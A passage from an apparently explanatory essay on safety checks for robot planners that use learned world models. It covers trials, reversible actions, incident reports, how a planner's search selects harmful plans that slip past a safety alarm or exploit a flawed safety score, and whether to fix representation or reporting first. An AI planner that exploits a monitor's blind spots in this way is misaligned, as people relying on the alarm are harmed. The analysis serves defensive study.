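This is 9.5% after 30 trials and 1% after 300. A small trial can also be too gentle to reveal the problem. A hot pan that touches a towel for one second may leave no mark.

Choosing reversible actions limits the damage from harms that nobody predicted. The robot could first put every pan, hot or not, on a bare tile and leave it there until someone confirms that it is cool. But a person or a program has to decide what counts as reversible or cautious, and can get this wrong for the same reason the preview is wrong, as the Cruise car's software did when it pulled the car over. Holding still isn't always safe either, as with the pan of wax.

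Incident reports help only after a harm or a near miss, but they can help with a loss at any stage because investigators work backwards from what happened. Uber's repairs after the Tempe crash, for example, addressed both the missing prediction and the late warning. Developers can also use the harm named in a report to build minimal pairs, label data and write new questions.

This depends on people noticing the harm and reporting it, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging to regulators. Nobody has measured how much trials, reversible actions or incident reports reduce the harms that plan previews miss, so their entries in the table are based on reasoning and the two crashes.

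### When the planner searches for plans that pass

An alarm that works on ordinary plans can fail on the plans that a planner selects. Suppose an alarm misses 2% of harmful plans, independently of one another, and the planner prefers harmful shortcuts because they are faster than any safe plan. If it considers n shortcuts, the chance that at least one gets past the alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If the alarm's misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one shortcut is 2% for one shortcut, 18% for 10 and 87% for 100. The alarm is as accurate as before, but the planner ends up with a plan that the alarm misses.

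The problem also arises when the planner uses the readout as its score, because errors that make a plan look safer raise its rank. If 100 plans are equally safe and the readout's errors follow a bell curve, the top-ranked plan will look safer than it is by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. Searching more plans then improves the winning score without making the chosen plan any safer.

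Seo and colleagues found evidence of this in their block task. The ordinary latent filter's fallback policy picks the action with the highest predicted safety. Because the filter overestimated the safety of some unfamiliar actions, its fallback policy proposed unsafe actions. Treating disagreement among the networks as a failure cut the failure rate by a third. Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained their laptop-closing robot against a video predictor for too long.

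Berg and colleagues' planner adjusts actions to get the desired answers from its model. They measured the accuracy of those answers on actions from expert demonstrations, so it may be lower on the actions the planner finds. The high success rates show that the answers remained useful for pushing and stacking blocks. But those rates would be the same if some plans had harmful side effects that didn't count against success.

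Mootz and colleagues' guarantee has a similar gap, and they leave extending it from random actions to a planner's actions for future work.

Developers can reduce the problem by keeping one alarm out of the planner's score, applying it only to the final plan, and calibrating it on plans the planner has chosen. This doesn't solve the problem if the robot or a viewer keeps requesting new plans until the alarm stays off, because that is also a search for plans that don't trigger it. It would be safer to limit the number of attempts and then have someone look at the kitchen.

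### Whether to fix representation or reporting first

A developer with limited time has to decide whether to improve what the model represents or what it reports. One argument for starting with representation is that no display can show a fact that the latent state lacks. Another is that retraining the encoder changes what the numbers in the latent state mean, so any probe or decoder already fitted to them has to be retrained, and earlier work on the display may be wasted.

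Missing information also causes harm beyond the preview. A better display couldn't have corrected the fallback policy that learned to avoid lifting the wax, and in Tempe the missing path accounted for more lost time than the delayed alert.

Unreported harms are usually easier to fix than unrepresented ones. A developer can train a small classifier on a frozen world model without changing how the robot plans, while a new encoder may require retraining the whole model and testing the robot again. As models improve, a larger share of the missing harms may be ones the model represents but the preview doesn't show, because enlarging the predictor doesn't make the decoder draw details such as smoke.

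For most harms, it makes sense to try reporting first, because training a classifier on the predicted latent states also tests whether they contain the information. The developer stages the harm safely, measures the outcome and uses it to label the predicted states for training. If the classifier works on new minimal pairs, its output can be shown as a warning on the display. If it fails, the developer can use the same labels to train a separate safety encoder, and if that fails too, the robot probably needs another sensor. Until one of these works, someone should check the pan manually before the robot moves it near a towel.
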